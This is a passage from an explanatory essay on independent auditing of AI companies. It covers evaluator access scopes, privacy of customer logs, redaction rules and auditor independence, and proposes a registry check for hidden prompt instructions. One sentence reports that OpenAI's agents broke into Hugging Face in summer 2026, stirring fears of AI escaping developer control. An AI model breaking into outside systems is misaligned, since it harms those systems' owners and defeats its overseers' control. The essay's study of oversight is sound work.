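None of the published scopes includes production configurations or experiment records. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see source code and monitoring systems, but only as each evaluation requires. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A researcher who found the laptop instruction while studying a training run might have no right to investigate it.

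METR has broader access at Anthropic, which could include the company's prompts and experiments, but Anthropic's published terms don't mention either. The company's other evaluators have narrower tasks. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the part of a risk report that concerns chemical and biological weapons.

The scopes reflect the incidents that prompted them. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and public concern turned to systems that escape their developers' control. Hidden commercial or political instructions are a different problem, and no incident has forced companies to open their experiment records.

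### Privacy

Sampling logs conflicts with excluding customer data from an audit. A full prompt may include details of the user's illnesses or debts, but an auditor who can't see it can't confirm that the inserted text is harmless. Under Anthropic's rule, METR could still compare template fingerprints with a registry if Anthropic provided both, but it couldn't read the users' text around the templates.

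One solution is to run the auditor's program on the company's computers, where it removes the inserted text, checks the fingerprint and reports only whether it matches. The auditor must be able to confirm that the company runs the program unaltered, which is another use for attestation. When a person has to look at the data, Brundage and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored devices.

The auditor could also ask a panel of volunteers to authorize the company to release the records of their requests. The auditor could then compare those records with the answers the volunteers saved. This would avoid exposing other users' conversations, but the panel might miss configurations that few users receive.

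### Redaction

Companies also limit what assessors can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information, such as details of training and computing power, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

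An earlier project shows how much a company may remove. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That project was separate from the embedded team, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will treat the team's reports.

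OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it, such as a tip about a hidden instruction, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to redact the results of a registry check than to redact the prompts themselves. An auditor and the company could agree in advance to always publish the number of requests drawn, the number that matched no entry, the share of traffic left unexplained and the countries concerned. A competitor would learn almost nothing from this information. If 40 of 3,000 requests had no matching entry, the public would know that something was wrong even if the company redacted all 40 prompts.

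### Independence

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. As recently as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control over publications, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

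The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Being watched would do little harm to a random draw made after the company has committed to its log, but before then it could reveal which group of users the auditor planned to examine.

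Staff access is also disputed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For a registry audit, the engineers who run experiments would be the most useful to interview, and a message thread about a retail partner could reveal more than thousands of the chatbot's answers.

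Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR's team at Anthropic works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This separation protects secrets, but a registry audit would need someone to compare answers collected outside the company with its internal records. At a minimum, the outside team should be able to send its findings to the inside team, which should be able to report whether a registered configuration explains them.

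Who pays an auditor also affects the auditor's independence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories received a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A similar fund for chatbot audits could collect fees from every large deployer, assign the auditors at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the log draws.
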